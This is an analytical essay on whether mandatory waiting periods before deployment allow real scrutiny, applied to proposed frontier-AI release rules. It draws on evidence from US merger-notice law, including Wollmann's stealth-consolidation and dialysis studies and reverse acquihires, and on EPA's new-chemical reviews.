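# Do mandatory waiting periods before deployment allow real scrutiny?

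## What a waiting period is meant to do, and how to tell whether it works

A mandatory waiting period requires a company or government that plans some action to notify an authority and then hold off for a fixed number of days. Companies in the United States must already wait when they merge, make a new chemical or start a drug trial, and the US government must wait when it sells arms abroad. In 2026 the argument reached artificial intelligence. In June President Trump signed an order asking AI developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before wider release. An earlier draft set the window at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. In November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for frontier AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model for its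 own AI research.

The practical question for AI is whether thirty or ninety days between notice and release would let anyone find a problem and fix it. The AI rules are too new to have much of a record, but some of the older regimes have run for decades.

### The terms

A notice is a filing that tells an authority about a planned action. The trigger is the legal test for who must file a notice, based on a size, category, capability or event. The waiting period is the fixed time after filing during which the action may not go ahead.

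The most important feature of a waiting period is what happens if the authority has said nothing by the last day. Suppose a company files notice of a new product on 1 March and the law sets a period of ninety days. If the authority is still silent when the period ends, the company may go ahead under deemed clearance, but under an approval regime it must wait for explicit approval, however long that takes.

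| Day | What happens | Under deemed clearance | Under approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1 March) | Company files its notice | Clock starts | Clock starts |
| 50 | A busy reviewer opens the file | 40 days left to object | 40 days left to a target date |
| 70 | Reviewer asks for a missing test result | Company can answer slowly | Company wants to answer fast |
| 90 (30 May) | Reviewer is still unsure | Company starts selling | Company waits |
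| 140 | Reviewer finishes and finds a serious fault | Customers have had the product for 50 days | No customer has it |

The reviewer did the same work at the same speed in both columns. When an understaffed authority reviews slowly, deemed clearance lets products launch unexamined, which puts the public at risk. Requiring approval instead creates a queue, which delays the applicant and keeps harmless products from people who would have benefited from them.

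Hold power is an authority's legal power to stop an action or extend the wait. An authority without it can only read, ask and advise. US merger law combines hold power with deemed clearance, which lets companies proceed if the authority doesn't act in time. The Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* for fiscal 2025 describes the procedure. Companies typically wait 30 days while the Commission or the Justice Department's Antitrust Division reviews the merger. During that time, the reviewing agency can demand more documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. If the agency still takes no action, they may close the deal. AI companies disagree about whether they want an authority with hold power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposal, whose evaluator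 cannot block a release, with Anthropic's, under which the government could block or reverse one.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though each law defines the category differently. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the models that the June order covers as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, a standard that rises as models improve. Some lawmakers prefer to count the computing used in training, because a developer can add it up before anyone has tested the model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the usual thresholds are 10^25 or 10^26. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while ten thousand such chips would take just under four months.

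Pre-release access lets outsiders test a model before customers use it. The testers might ask the model to break into a computer system or help make a pathogen, then judge how much real help it gave. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this under voluntary agreements with developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cyber, biological and chemical risks as the focus. If the testers find a problem, the developer can retrain the model, add filters, restrict who gets it, or postpone the release.

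A waiting period has to be long enough to set up access, run tests, and fix any problems they find. If setting up access takes a week and testing takes two, a thirty-day period leaves nine days to fix a problem and test the fix.

### Four things a wait can do

The obvious purpose of a waiting period is to allow inspection before a step that is hard to undo. Until Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act in 1976, American companies could merge before antitrust agencies had reviewed the deal. *How to Get Away with Merger*, by the economist Thomas Wollmann, describes rivals merging quietly in the hope that their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone noticed. Senator Philip Hart complained in 1975 that the agencies had to learn of mergers from the press, so they could miss a deal that the Wall Street Journal didn't report. Even when an agency proved in court that a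 completed merger was unlawful, judges often would not unwind it. Some AI releases are also hard to undo, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

A wait also gives the authority time to bargain. In fiscal 2025 the two US merger agencies took 18 enforcement actions. In nine of these the companies changed the deal without a contested lawsuit, either through a formal settlement or by restructuring it after the agency raised concerns. The companies dropped four more deals before any lawsuit, and the agencies sued over the other five. Some of the lawsuits also led to changed deals. To settle one, UnitedHealth and Amedisys, a rival it was buying, agreed to sell at least 164 home health and hospice locations. A company that can wait out the period has little reason to concede anything, so the authority needs some power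 to hold up the deal, or the company must at least fear a lawsuit.

Preparation is different because it can work even when the authority has no power to stop anything and the reviewers find no fault in the plan. If a new AI model is unusually good at breaking into software, the people who run power grids and banks would want access before attackers get it. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the June order lets developers and the government choose trusted partners for early access. But defenders can prepare only if someone tells them, so a confidential notice that stays in a government office doesn't help them.

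A waiting period can also deter bad plans, because a company that expects an authority to stop one may never file it. Walker (2017), chief economic adviser to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), described the extreme case, in which a perfect merger regime would deter every harmful merger and so would have no harm left to block directly.

Amodei's proposed wait also aims to slow down AI research done by AI. That kind of delay works whether or not anybody examines the model, so it should be measured by the time gained. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a 60-day wait to a forecasting model of AI progress and estimated that it would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. During the wait, companies would continue research with their previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse.

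### Five tests

To judge a waiting period by more than its intentions, one can ask the same five questions of any regime.

1. Did people file notices when they owed them? Answering this takes some count of the actions that comes from outside the filing system. It also helps to separate people who broke the rule from people whom the trigger never reached. About 4,000 US dialysis clinics changed hands between 1996 and 2017, Wollmann found, and the law required notice for only around half of those changes.
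2. Did anyone qualified look? A filing that a clerk stamps is still a filing. In fiscal 2025 one of the US agencies opened at least an initial investigation in 9.7 percent of the merger cases where it could have gone further. For an AI model the equivalent facts are who tested it, for how long, and with what access.
3. Did they find anything? What counts most is a problem that the company did not know about or had not disclosed.
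4. Did the action change? The company might accept a condition, postpone, withdraw or redesign.
5. Were outcomes better than they would otherwise have been? This is the one that matters in the end and the hardest to answer, because it needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. The estimate has to include the cost of making harmless plans wait.

A regime can do well on the first four and fail the last if reviewers spend their time securing changes that make no difference. The reverse can also happen. Where deterrence is strong, reviewers find and change little because the worst plans are never submitted.

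### Why a low rate of objection proves little

Companies reported 2,006 deals to the US merger agencies in fiscal 2025. The agencies demanded more documents in 41 cases, or 2.1 percent of those where the law allowed it. Of their 18 enforcement actions, 16 concerned reported deals, which is fewer than one for every hundred deals reported. These low rates could mean that the agencies approve deals with little scrutiny, or that companies know the rules and do not propose deals they would lose.

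Suppose an authority receives 1,000 notices in a year and stops 20 of the plans, and that without any rule companies would have carried out 100 harmful plans. Here are two ways the authority could end up stopping 20.

| | Bad plans deterred | Bad plans missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans companies would like to carry out | 1,080 | 1,000 |
| Harmful ones among them | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful plans dropped before filing | 80 | 0 |
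| Notices filed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Notices stopped | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful plans that go ahead | 0 | 80 |

The objection rate is 2 percent in both columns, although the rule in the first prevented 100 harms and the rule in the second prevented only 20. A rising rate would not necessarily mean that a rule was preventing more harm, either. If companies in the first column filed 50 of the 80 plans they now drop, and reviewers caught every one, the authority would stop 70 of 1,050 notices. Its objection rate would rise to 6.7 percent, but the rule would still prevent 100 harms in total.

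The deterrence column's ratio of four dropped plans to every one stopped is plausible. A 2007 survey of legal professionals for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, described in a VoxEU column, found about five mergers abandoned or altered for every one that the authorities blocked or modified. The CMA's *Wider Benefits of Competition Policy and Enforcement* (2023) repeats survey estimates that companies abandon 4 to 18 percent of proposed mergers, and restructure another 2 to 15 percent, because they expect trouble from the authorities. These ranges are wide and based on what people told surveyors rather than on what companies did, and Walker calls the answers impressionistic. The CMA also notes that authorities deter some good mergers, though it judges the loss relatively small.

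More data from decided cases will not help because, as Davies and Ormosi (2013) explain in *The Impact of Competition Policy*, those cases are not a fair sample of all the cases there could have been, and the missing ones may well be the most harmful.

An easy check can help tell the two columns apart. The authority can go back to the 980 plans it let through and count how many turned out badly. If the harm is visible by then, it would find none in the first column and 80 in the second. But finding none could also mean that only 20 bad plans ever existed and the rule deterred nobody. Detecting deterrence requires watching what companies do when the rule changes.

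### Designs that can separate the two

Lawmakers sometimes change a threshold so that companies suddenly no longer have to give notice of a whole class of actions. If the rule had been deterring bad plans, companies should then attempt more of them. If reviewers had instead been missing bad plans, the number of attempts should barely change, since companies were already trying.

A 2001 change in US merger law came close to an experiment in removing advance notice. Lawmakers exempt small mergers from notice because they assume these deals seldom hurt competition, as *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains. The main threshold rose that year from $10 million to $50 million, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), and notices fell by 70 percent. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared newly exempt deals with larger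 deals that still required notice, and within each group compared mergers between competitors with all other mergers. These comparisons help rule out changes in the economy, which would affect every group. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that size range rose sharply relative to other mergers. The larger deals showed no such gap. Companies had been holding back from merging with competitors when they expected the government to review the deal.

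That is good evidence of deterrence, but it does not address the fifth test. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that more mergers between rivals do not necessarily mean higher prices or worse service. Wollmann later found worse outcomes in one industry, dialysis, where patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86 percent after exempt purchases sharply concentrated a local market. It is less clear how far this applies to industries where lives are not at stake.

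The weaker notice rule also left researchers with worse data for judging it. The original study had to leave out roughly 60 percent of deals because nobody had published their prices. Wollmann examined those deals in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* and found the same surge in mergers between rivals after 2001, which suggests that some companies kept prices quiet to avoid attention. Including these deals raised the estimate of how much output the exempt mergers had consolidated from $273 billion to $658 billion.

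Bunching is a subtler sign. Suppose a notice rule starts at $100 million, and about ten deals a year normally take place at each nearby price. If sixteen take place at $99 million and four at $101 million, then about six companies probably reduced the price of their deals to avoid giving notice. Dates can bunch too, and a cluster of decisions in the last week before a deadline suggests that the deadline is driving them. Bunching shows that people are responding to the rule, but they may have nothing to hide and merely want to avoid the fee and the delay, so reviewers also need to check what happened afterwards. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) found evidence that companies shape deals to avoid merger review, and that product prices rose afterwards. The share values of the buyers' competitors also rose, as one would expect if investors foresaw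 weaker competition.

A changed default means that lawmakers switch a regime from deemed clearance to approval, or back, while the same kinds of plans keep coming in. Congress did this for new chemicals in 2016. In the deterrence column of the example, the switch should change little except the length of the queue, because the bad plans had already been deterred. In the other column, the effect depends on why reviewers were missing bad plans. If they kept running out of time, stops should climb from 20 towards 100. If they could not recognise a bad plan, extra time won't help and the count stays at 20. Since it would also stay at 20 under good deterrence, the check on cleared cases is still necessary. New defaults also tend to come with new staff and legal standards, so it is hard to attribute a change to the default alone. Companies often withdraw a filing when they expect a refusal, so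 the count has to include withdrawals.

All of these designs need many cases. Wollmann's 2023 paper used data on more than 123,000 mergers, whereas only a handful of companies release frontier models, and they release few each year. For AI, the evidence will have to come mostly from the reviewers' own work: what they tested, what they found that the developer had missed, and what the developer did about it. If a developer kept training models to just under 10^26 FLOP, that would be worth asking about, but with so few models no statistical test could rule out coincidence.

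## Merger notices: thirty days before closing

American merger law is a good first case because economists could study how companies behaved after Congress removed part of the notice requirement. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, whether companies must give notice depends mainly on the price of the deal. In 2026 they need not report mergers worth less than about $134 million, according to Wollmann, and the threshold changes each year with gross national product. Some larger deals are also exempt if one of the companies is small, judged by its sales and recorded assets. That exemption favours companies whose value lies in patents and know-how they developed themselves, which accountants seldom record as assets. According to Wollmann, a buyer in 2022 could pay almost $404 million for such a company without filing, when the ordinary threshold was $101 million.

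### From the filing to the courtroom

Buyer and seller each send a form to both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and the thirty-day clock starts once the forms are complete. The wait is fifteen days if the buyer is offering shareholders cash directly or buying from a company in bankruptcy. Only one agency may investigate a given deal, so the two must agree on who takes a worrying filing before either investigates. They call this step clearance, even though a deal that one agency "clears" to the other is under suspicion.

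Companies can ask for early termination, which ends the wait as soon as the agencies are satisfied. Otherwise the companies may close when the thirty days run out. A lack of objection does not make the merger legal, and the agencies can still sue over it years later.

If investigators need more time, the buyer can withdraw its notice and refile within two business days, which restarts the waiting period without a second fee. Companies agree to this hoping to avoid a second request, a demand for documents and data that can take months to answer. After a second request, the final thirty days start only once the companies have complied, so they partly control the length of the wait. Staff therefore often ask them to sign a timing agreement, a promise not to close for some weeks or months after complying, while the agency finishes its work and prepares for court. For the few deals that get this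 far, the wait commonly lasts most of a year, although the law firm Akin (2026), which tracks the reviews, found them getting shorter.

To block a merger, the FTC or DOJ has to sue and persuade a judge. The agencies' *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* describes one lawsuit that stopped a merger and one that failed. Edwards Lifesciences wanted to buy JenaValve, which was developing a device to treat a potentially fatal heart condition. One day before signing, Edwards had bought another developer of the same kind of device, so the JenaValve deal would have put the only two companies with clinical trials under one owner. The FTC sued, a judge ordered the companies not to close, and they abandoned the deal. The FTC also sued to stop the private equity firm GTCR from combining the two largest makers of coatings for medical devices. It lost, but the lawsuit had already pushed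 the companies into selling part of one coatings business.

### How many deals get a real look

In fiscal 2025, the antitrust agencies opened investigations into 189 of the reported deals. In roughly nine out of ten cases, the companies filed, waited and closed without one.

| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests | Share of eligible deals | Early termination requested | Early termination granted |
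|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 1,133 | 861 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 2,124 | 417 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 1,345 | 5 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 858 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 911 | 265 |

The number of deals more than doubled in 2021, but second requests rose by only about a third, then fell back in 2022. At the 2020 rate, the agencies would have issued about a hundred in 2021 and ninety in 2022. The boom may have brought in more harmless deals. Staffing may also have limited the number of thorough reviews, in which case deals that nobody had time to examine went ahead under deemed clearance. The agencies stopped granting early termination in February 2021, when filings were surging, and resumed in 2025. In between, companies with harmless deals had to wait the full thirty days.

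Enforcement actions fell from 32 in fiscal 2024, by the FTC's count, to 18 in fiscal 2025. The agencies say they tried to count an abandoned deal in the newer report only when their own scrutiny had found a competition problem, so some of the drop may come from how they counted.

Larger deals were more likely to draw a second request: four of the 19 worth more than $10 billion did, compared with four of the 542 worth less than $300 million. The low rate among small deals matters because the strongest research on merger notices shows that they can be harmful in at least some industries.

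### What companies did when they no longer had to file

Wollmann (2018) estimated in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* that the 2001 change in the filing threshold led to 324 extra mergers between competitors a year. The acquired companies had average revenue of about $16 million, so the extra mergers consolidated about $53 billion of output over ten years. Wollmann's larger totals, which run to hundreds of billions, cover all exempt mergers between competitors, including those that would have happened anyway.

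Before 2001, the agencies blocked an average of 13 mergers a year across the economy. Even counting the larger number that companies restructured under pressure, it is hard to reach 324 unless the rule worked mostly by deterring companies from proposing mergers.

Wollmann checked whether the result depended on an odd comparison group or a single industry. The estimates barely changed when he dropped every deal above $150 million, so that the remaining larger deals were closer in size to the exempt ones, or when he left out software companies. His measure of competition is weaker. He counted two companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and Stapp objects that these codes are far too broad. Two funeral homes a thousand miles apart share a code, for example. In 52 of 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, the official industry was at least a hundred times the size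 of the market that the conspirators had rigged.

Broad industry codes should obscure an effect rather than create one, since mergers between distant funeral homes face little antitrust risk, reported or not. Reduced paperwork alone can't explain why exempt mergers within a code increased relative to other exempt mergers, which were spared the same paperwork. Stapp's explanation is harder to dismiss. He suggests that companies in the same industry may have been avoiding harmless mergers for fear of a mistaken challenge. If so, the notice rule was deterring good deals, and only evidence on what happened to customers can settle the matter.

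### Dialysis

Wollmann found that evidence in kidney dialysis. Patients need about three four-hour treatments a week, so they go to a clinic near home, and each area is its own small market. A clinic is worth about $4 million. With the threshold at $75 million, a company could buy 18 clinics without notifying regulators, but not 20. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, sets most of the prices, so clinics compete for patients on quality. Medicare's records show which patients were hospitalised and which died.

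To measure how much competition a purchase removed, he used the standard index of market concentration, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*. If two clinics each treat half of a town's patients and one buys the other, the index rises by 2 × 50 × 50, or 5,000 points. Under the agencies' 2010 guidelines, a rise of more than 200 points in an already concentrated market was enough to presume harm.

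Among purchases that companies had to report, the FTC's response closely followed the index. It almost never intervened where the buyer had no clinic nearby, but it forced a sale in nearly three quarters of cases where the index would have risen by about 2,000 points, and in nearly 90 percent at the top of the scale. Among exempt purchases it did almost nothing, even when the result was a local monopoly. The FTC had the same legal power over both groups, but it did not know the exempt purchases were happening. Wollmann also tested whether officials simply prefer to pursue big deals and found that size made no difference among reported mergers.

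After exempt purchases that sharply concentrated a local market, dialysis patients' yearly hospitalisation rate rose by 4 percentage points from a base of 64 percent, and about 16 of every hundred patients died in a year instead of 14. Quality had been steady before these purchases. Wollmann found no such decline after reported purchases that looked just as dangerous on paper, because the FTC had made the buyers sell the clinics that overlapped. Five years later, most of those clinics were still competing with the buyer. This also explains why an earlier study found no harm from mergers between national dialysis chains. Those mergers were large enough to report, so the FTC had already dealt with the most harmful parts.

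Wollmann then estimated what would have happened if companies had had to report every dialysis purchase from 1996 to 2017. He applied the enforcement rates for reported deals to the exempt ones, assumed that companies would not attempt many of the deals they expected to lose, and used a model of how clinics choose quality to estimate the lives saved. He put the benefit at about $2.1 billion and the extra cost to the government at $10 million. The calculation leaves out what companies would spend on filing, and it depends on the model, but costs would have to be about two hundred times larger to equal the estimated benefit.

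There are two reasons for caution in applying this to other regimes. Exempt deals required neither notice nor a wait, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from the thirty days. Dialysis mergers are also unusually easy to review. An official can find a bad one by counting clinics on a map, while nobody has an equivalent test for a new AI model, and the remedy is always to sell some of the clinics.

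### Staying under the line

In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma examined whether drug company acquisitions bunch just below the notice threshold. They were concerned that a company with a drug on the market might buy a smaller one developing a competing drug and then shut the project down. They found that buyers were less likely to continue projects that overlapped with their own products. They conservatively estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, which occurred disproportionately just below the threshold.

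Bunching at a threshold is hard to establish when the threshold is a round number, because people favor round prices anyway. In Wollmann's data, 293 deals had a price of exactly $50 million, which was also the new threshold, while none of four nearby bands, each $100,000 wide, held more than ten. Since 2005 the threshold has changed every year, to figures such as $126.4 million that people are unlikely to choose for any other reason, so a cluster there is stronger evidence that the threshold influenced the price. Wollmann found no bunching in dialysis, but he did find about twenty cases in which one large chain sold a single clinic to another. These sales removed unusually large amounts of competition, which would fit with chains selling clinics one at a time to keep each sale small.

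Companies can also avoid scrutiny of exempt deals by keeping quiet about them. Law firms advise clients that announcing such a deal may bring it to the agencies' notice, and after 2001 the number of mergers with undisclosed prices grew by nearly half relative to the rest. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest technology companies to list a decade of purchases they had not reported, and they listed hundreds. Some would have crossed the threshold if the law had counted debts the buyer took on or payments it deferred. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the vast majority of American mergers now escape review because the threshold keeps rising.

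In fiscal 2025, a company that ignored the rule could be fined up to $53,088 a day. Apart from failing to file, the usual offence is gun jumping, when the buyer starts running the other company before the wait is over. Verdun Oil agreed to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion, and according to the FTC's complaint, EP let Verdun and a sister company take over important parts of its daily business during the waiting period. The three companies paid $5.6 million, or 0.4 percent of the price. In a more serious case, the Justice Department accuses the investment firm KKR of altering documents in its filings, withholding others and sometimes not filing at all. The maximum penalty exceeds $650 million.

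The agencies received 31 late filings in fiscal 2025 from companies that had already closed their deals, and they generally waive the fine for an honest mistake. To find companies that do not come forward, they follow the news and listen to competitors and customers. So they are not much better placed to find unreported deals than they were when Senator Hart complained about relying on the Wall Street Journal.

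### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Since 2024 large technology companies have taken over much of some AI startups without buying them. They hire a startup's founders and leading researchers and license its technology, while the startup carries on as a separate company. Lawyers call this a reverse acquihire. In the best-known early case, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, Microsoft paid Inflection AI $620 million to license its models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the staff Microsoft had hired. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, which is roughly what would have happened in a sale. Later in 2024 Amazon hired the founders and about two thirds of the employees of Adept AI, a startup valued at more than $1 billion, and Google struck a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI.

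The largest deal so far came in December 2025. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to pay $17 billion to license technology from Groq, a smaller chip company. It also hired several Groq executives, including the founder. The price is more than a hundred times the filing threshold. Nvidia and Groq apparently filed nothing, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026).

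ML Strategies explains that companies owe notice when one acquires "assets or stock", and hiring another company's staff counts as neither. An exclusive licence can count as an asset because the buyer ends up controlling the technology, but Nvidia's licence was non-exclusive, so Groq still owns its designs and can license them to others. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, points out that this leaves out startups that remain legally independent after losing the people and technology that might have made them serious competitors.

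Under Rule 801.90, the agencies disregard any device that companies adopt to avoid notice and look at the substance of the transaction instead. To use the rule against Nvidia, the government would have to show that avoiding the filing was the purpose and that Nvidia had, in substance, bought Groq's assets. The FTC's top antitrust official gave some support to the first point in March 2026, when he said that these deals appear designed solely to avoid the reporting rules (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The second may be harder to prove, since companies can truthfully say that they wanted the engineers and had no use for the rest.

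The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January that the agency was beginning to examine whether companies should have reported such deals. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic senators, urged the FTC and the Justice Department not to let the companies avoid the usual review. The Justice Department had opened an investigation of the Groq deal soon after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia defends the deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs. The 1976 Act was meant to let investigators review deals before they took effect, but here they are examining one after the founder has already changed employers.

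Britain's Competition and Markets Authority handled Microsoft's deal differently, deciding in 2024 that hiring Inflection's team, together with the licence and know-how that came with it, could count as a merger. It then found no threat to competition. The British test is whether enterprises have ceased to be distinct. This is looser and harder to design around, but companies cannot always tell in advance whether a deal falls under it. Drafters of AI laws face the same trade-off when they decide which models a notice rule covers.

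### The longer form, and the cost of routine filings

While some deals fell outside the system, the agencies tried to learn more from the notices they received. The form had hardly changed since 1978. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a new one with 20 additional categories of documents and information, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes Down New HSR Form* (2026). Companies had to explain the deal and the markets where they competed, so that staff could spot problems within the first thirty days. The FTC said the new form more than tripled the time and expense of filing.

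Companies rushed to file before the new form took effect on 10 February 2025. They reported 213 deals that month, compared with 139 in February 2024. In March they reported only 75, the lowest monthly figure in ten years outside the first pandemic spring. The total for the two months, 288, was slightly higher than in the same months of 2024, so the form seems to have affected when companies filed more than whether they merged.

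The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck the form down. According to National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026), the judge held that the FTC had not shown the form to be "necessary and appropriate" for finding unlawful mergers. WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026) reports the FTC's objection that he had applied the wrong standard by requiring an example of a harmful merger that the extra information would have prevented.

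Evidence that the new questions would catch harmful mergers is hard to produce, because an agency rarely learns what it missed. The FTC could have taken mergers that it let through and that later raised prices, and checked whether answers to the new questions would have revealed the problem. Instead, it relied partly on Wollmann's research. According to Wollmann's website, the rule cited his finding that enforcement falls by about 90 percent when companies do not have to report. But his studies compare some notice with none, so they provide strong evidence for making companies file and little evidence about how long the form should be.

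On 19 March 2026, an appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the FTC's appeal, so the old form returned, although companies may still use the new one. That month the agencies asked for public comments and said they might write another rule. In August, Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026) still advised companies to watch for one.

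The lawsuit reflects an older complaint that merger notices are mostly expensive routine. The figures partly support this. In fiscal 2025, companies in about 1,750 of the eligible deals paid lawyers and filing fees and waited for an agency that never opened an investigation. Early termination shortens the wait, but the agencies granted it to fewer than a third of those who asked. Wollmann proposes a simple disclosure for small deals, which would cost companies little and still tell the agencies what is happening. The dialysis results suggest that this would help most, since the harmful purchases were the ones nobody had to report. The 2025 form instead asked more of companies that were already filing.

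## New chemicals: ninety days before manufacture

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wants to make or import a new chemical must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts. Until 2016 the company could begin on day 91 if EPA had not acted, a default similar to that of the merger notice law, also passed in 1976. Congress then changed the default, as it had for new medicines in 1962, and companies now have to wait until EPA makes a finding about the chemical's risk. The notice itself stayed much the same, so the two defaults can be compared.

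### What a company files

A chemical counts as new if it is not on EPA's inventory of substances in commercial use. When reviews began in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already in use, and their makers did not have to give notice. For a new chemical, the company describes what it is, how it will be made and used, how much the company expects to produce, and how workers and the environment might be exposed to it. The company must submit any test results it already has but does not have to run any tests.

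*Chemical Regulation* (2005), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that most notices contained no test data and only about 15 percent included health or safety tests. Some tests take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies must also tell EPA if their tests find a substantial risk, which can discourage testing. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that, according to EPA officials, companies still need to provide only what they know or can reasonably find out, even after the 2016 amendment, though the agency can order tests after reading the notice.

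To fill the gap, reviewers look for a tested chemical with a similar molecular structure and use models to predict the new one's toxicity. The models work better for some kinds of harm than for others. A 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries compared predictions for a group of polymers with real tests. The models were highly accurate for rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for algae growth. EPA said its models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard, but it based this on limited studies and had not validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory use.

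Reviewers also depend on the company's forecasts. If production grows tenfold after the review, exposure may grow as much, and the company usually doesn't have to notify EPA again. The agency can change this with a significant new use rule, which names certain uses of a chemical and requires a new notice and another 90-day wait before anyone starts them. GAO found in 2005 that EPA had issued such rules for only a small percentage of new chemicals.

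### Before 2016, silence meant yes

Companies filed 40,151 premanufacture notices between 1979 and June 2016, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. Staff screened each one and sent only about a fifth to a detailed review. EPA says it dropped the rest from further review, and the companies were free to sell those chemicals.

EPA changed a fair number of plans. Companies withdrew 2,082 notices when they faced EPA action. Another 1,729 chemicals reached the market under a consent order, an agreement that might require workplace protections or a toxicity test once production reaches a certain volume. EPA wrote significant new use rules for a further 1,557. Together these make up about 13 percent of notices, a far higher rate of action than the merger agencies'.

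Some of the withdrawn chemicals may have been harmless. EPA officials told GAO that companies often gave up when the agency asked for tests, because they doubted that sales would cover the cost. By contrast, in 1984 EPA found that four new chemicals for metalworking fluids would pose an unreasonable risk. Mixing them with nitrites produced a substance that causes cancer in laboratory animals, so the agency banned the mixture.

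It is harder to tell whether the reviewers missed much. In 2009 GAO reported that 85 percent of notices still lacked health or safety tests and that EPA did not often use its power to demand more information. Under deemed clearance, missing data favoured the company, since EPA had to justify any restriction before the 90 days ran out.

### After 2016, a finding for every chemical

EPA must now choose one of five findings. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start manufacture. With any other finding, EPA must issue an order. One of those findings is that the agency has too little information to judge, so missing data now counts against the company.

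| | 1979 to June 2016 | Since June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| If EPA is silent on day 90 | Company may start | Company waits |
| Notices of all kinds per year | About 640 (fiscal 2010 to 2015) | About 310 (to November 2024) |
| Health or safety tests | In about 15 percent of notices | Law still requires none before filing |
| Formal finding by EPA | About 20 percent of notices | Every chemical, before manufacture |
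| Order restricting the chemical | 4 percent of notices | 56 percent of completed reviews |
| Withdrawn | 5 percent, facing EPA action | About 21 percent, for any reason |
| Finished within 90 days | Wait ended on day 90 unless EPA acted | 3 to 14 percent a year (2017 to 2021) |

GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) has newer figures on orders and withdrawals. In the six years to May 2022, EPA finished 1,201 premanufacture reviews. It allowed 533 chemicals without an order and 655 with one, held back 13 until the companies had run tests, and banned none outright.

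The share of chemicals under an order is about thirteen times what it was. This could be because reviewers had been running out of time under the old default and letting unsafe chemicals through. But Congress changed the legal standard along with the default, so many of the new orders may reflect missing data on chemicals that are safe.

Whether EPA puts an order on a chemical also seems to depend a lot on officials. The law did not change between 2017 and 2021, but EPA put an order on 88 percent of the chemicals it finished reviewing in 2017, 18 percent in 2019 and 58 percent in 2021. Some of the chemicals without an order had a significant new use rule instead, which accounts for part of the difference. But new chemicals are unlikely to have become so much safer in two years and then more dangerous again.

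Companies now file about half as many notices. *Tracking Progress* (2023), by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, points to the filing fee, which rose from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018. Companies filed about 28 premanufacture notices a month in 2017 and 2018, and roughly half that in 2019. But filings had already fallen from about 50 a month before the amendment, so the fee cannot explain the whole drop. As with mergers, the drop alone does not show whether the plans that companies didn't file were harmful.

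### Ninety days that last a year

In every year from 2017 to 2022, more than half of the premanufacture reviews EPA finished took over 180 days. EPA (2019) aimed to meet the statutory timeline on every notice by September 2022. In the first months of 2022 it finished 20 premanufacture reviews, none within 90 days.

These percentages can make an agency look worse when it finishes its oldest cases, so it helps to group the notices by the year they arrived. In May 2022, EPA's reviews were still unfinished for 10 percent of the premanufacture notices it received in 2018, 27 percent of those from 2020 and 79 percent of those from 2021.

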